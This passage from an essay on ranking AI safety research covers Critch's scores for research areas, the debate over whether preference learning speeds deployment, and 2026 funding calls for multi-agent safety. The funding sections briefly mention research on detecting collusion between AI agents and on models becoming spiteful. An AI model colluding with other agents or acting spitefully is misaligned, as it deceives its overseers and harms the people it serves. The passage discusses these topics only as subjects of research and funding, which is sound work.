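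Only some conflict research belongs in this shared portfolio. Gloor says basic research on bargaining and decision theory could be very effective at reducing downside risks and is also important for other reasons. He even more strongly recommends AI policy that prevents arms races, which he thinks is good from every perspective. Work that would help only after humanity is gone fits less well, because upside-focused people would gain little from funding it.

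### Critch's ranking of safety research

Even people who share a goal can rank projects very differently. Andrew Critch and David Krueger declined to rank the 29 research directions in their 2020 agenda on human survival. Five months later, Critch published scores for ten existing research areas, based on how much he thought new contributions to each would help prevent AI from causing extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective.

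| Score out of 10 | Research areas |
|---|---|
| 8 | Interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach decisions), accountability |
| 7 | Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into a decision) |
| 6 | Human–robot interaction, fairness |
| 4 | Avoiding side effects |
| 3 | Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) |
| 2 | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
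| 1 | Preference learning, robustness in unfamiliar conditions |

Critch gave multi-agent learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He thought the most useful projects help separately trained agents cooperate in competitive settings, since destructive conflicts between fleets could harm bystanders. But even these projects might make it easier for machines to exclude humans. The score describes the typical contribution to the field, so it is weak evidence about the value of the best conflict research.

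Critch's low score for preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, was more controversial. He argued that progress in preference learning, and in alignment generally, lets companies deploy powerful AI sooner and leaves society less time to agree on rules. He preferred research that shows a future regulation is technically possible, because companies then find it harder to dismiss it as unrealistic.

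Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Critch's post that alignment also helps directly, because systems are less likely to pursue something nobody wants if developers can better control what they try to do. He also questioned the assumption that companies deploy a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Suppose a company instead deploys a system when its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 6 to 8, the company can deploy a system with a speed of 2 instead of 4, and users get a more reliable product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in deployment decisions that better research mostly makes deployment happen sooner.

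Other critics challenged the link with regulation. Rohin Shah argued that companies would need methods like preference learning to meet vague legal demands, such as that AI be fair. Daniel Filan warned that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for safety, as when established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Kosoy wanted more evidence on how fast each area would progress without extra help, how hard each problem is, and whether society could align AI with everyone's interests before it could align a single system with a single user.

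These disagreements are mostly about facts. Critch and Christiano both wanted to prevent an existential catastrophe, but Critch thought alignment research generally didn't help and Christiano thought it did. Companies have since made training on human feedback, a form of preference learning, a standard part of building chatbots. This fits Critch's forecast that preference learning would not stay neglected, but it doesn't show whether the research made people safer. For someone choosing a career in 2026, his scores are more useful as a record of one argument than as current advice.

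### Who pays for this work now?

The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 towards its 2026 work on reducing s-risks, which is mainly research on undesirable AI personas and SPIs.

Much more money now comes from organisations that give reasons other than suffering-focused ethics. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains that most safety tests examine models in isolation, although millions of agents from different organisations may soon interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) says that companies will have commercial reasons to solve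 some of these problems, but that others will "fall through the gaps".

The research topics in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* overlap considerably with those in earlier sections. It asks for ways to detect collusion, make commitments that depend on each other, and renegotiate when agreements break down, and it cites all three of the 2020 agendas. Its list of topics doesn't mention surrogate goals, SPIs or spite, though applicants may propose other topics.

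ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a larger programme, with nearly £50 million for tools and research that let agents coordinate securely, so they can save people time and make valuable new transactions possible. A government could support this without holding any view about the far future.

For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners raised £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents this as a way to build public confidence in AI. The institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the programme to misaligned systems that might endanger collective security. These two programmes don't show that alignment is more neglected than conflict research, because AI companies do a great deal of alignment research themselves and some of ARIA's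 money pays for tools that have little to do with preventing conflict.

### What a grant reveals about values

The funders of the 2026 call offered funding for research on collusion and conditional commitments, and gave reasons that have nothing to do with suffering. This is decent evidence that people without suffering-focused ethics can have good reason to support such work. It doesn't show that the funders would rank either topic above alignment, since the call was only for multi-agent research.

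Links between funders can make agreement look broader than it is. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute both gave grants for the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on training that might make models spiteful. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, which has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Foresight Institute's grant is better evidence that people without a suffering-focused view value the work. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security asks for ways to prevent collusion and help groups coordinate, and gives no suffering-focused reason.

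A funder's stated aims can fit several moral views. According to the wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organisation gave about $30 million in 2025 and focuses on conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might choose these topics. But the entry describes the first two as existential risks, so an upside-focused person could choose them too.

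A missing grant is even harder to interpret. A funder may think a project is worthless, expect someone else to pay for it, or have received no good application. Staffing also affects which work gets done. The Center on Long-Term Risk cut back its community building in 2025 after several people left, not because its values had changed.

A better way to separate values from beliefs would be to ask people with different moral views to rank the same list of projects, with each project's costs and effects specified. Differences in their rankings would then come mostly from values. Researchers could next ask everyone to rank the projects again using their own estimates of the effects. If the rankings changed a lot, better evidence about what each project achieves would do more to settle priorities than further argument about ethics.
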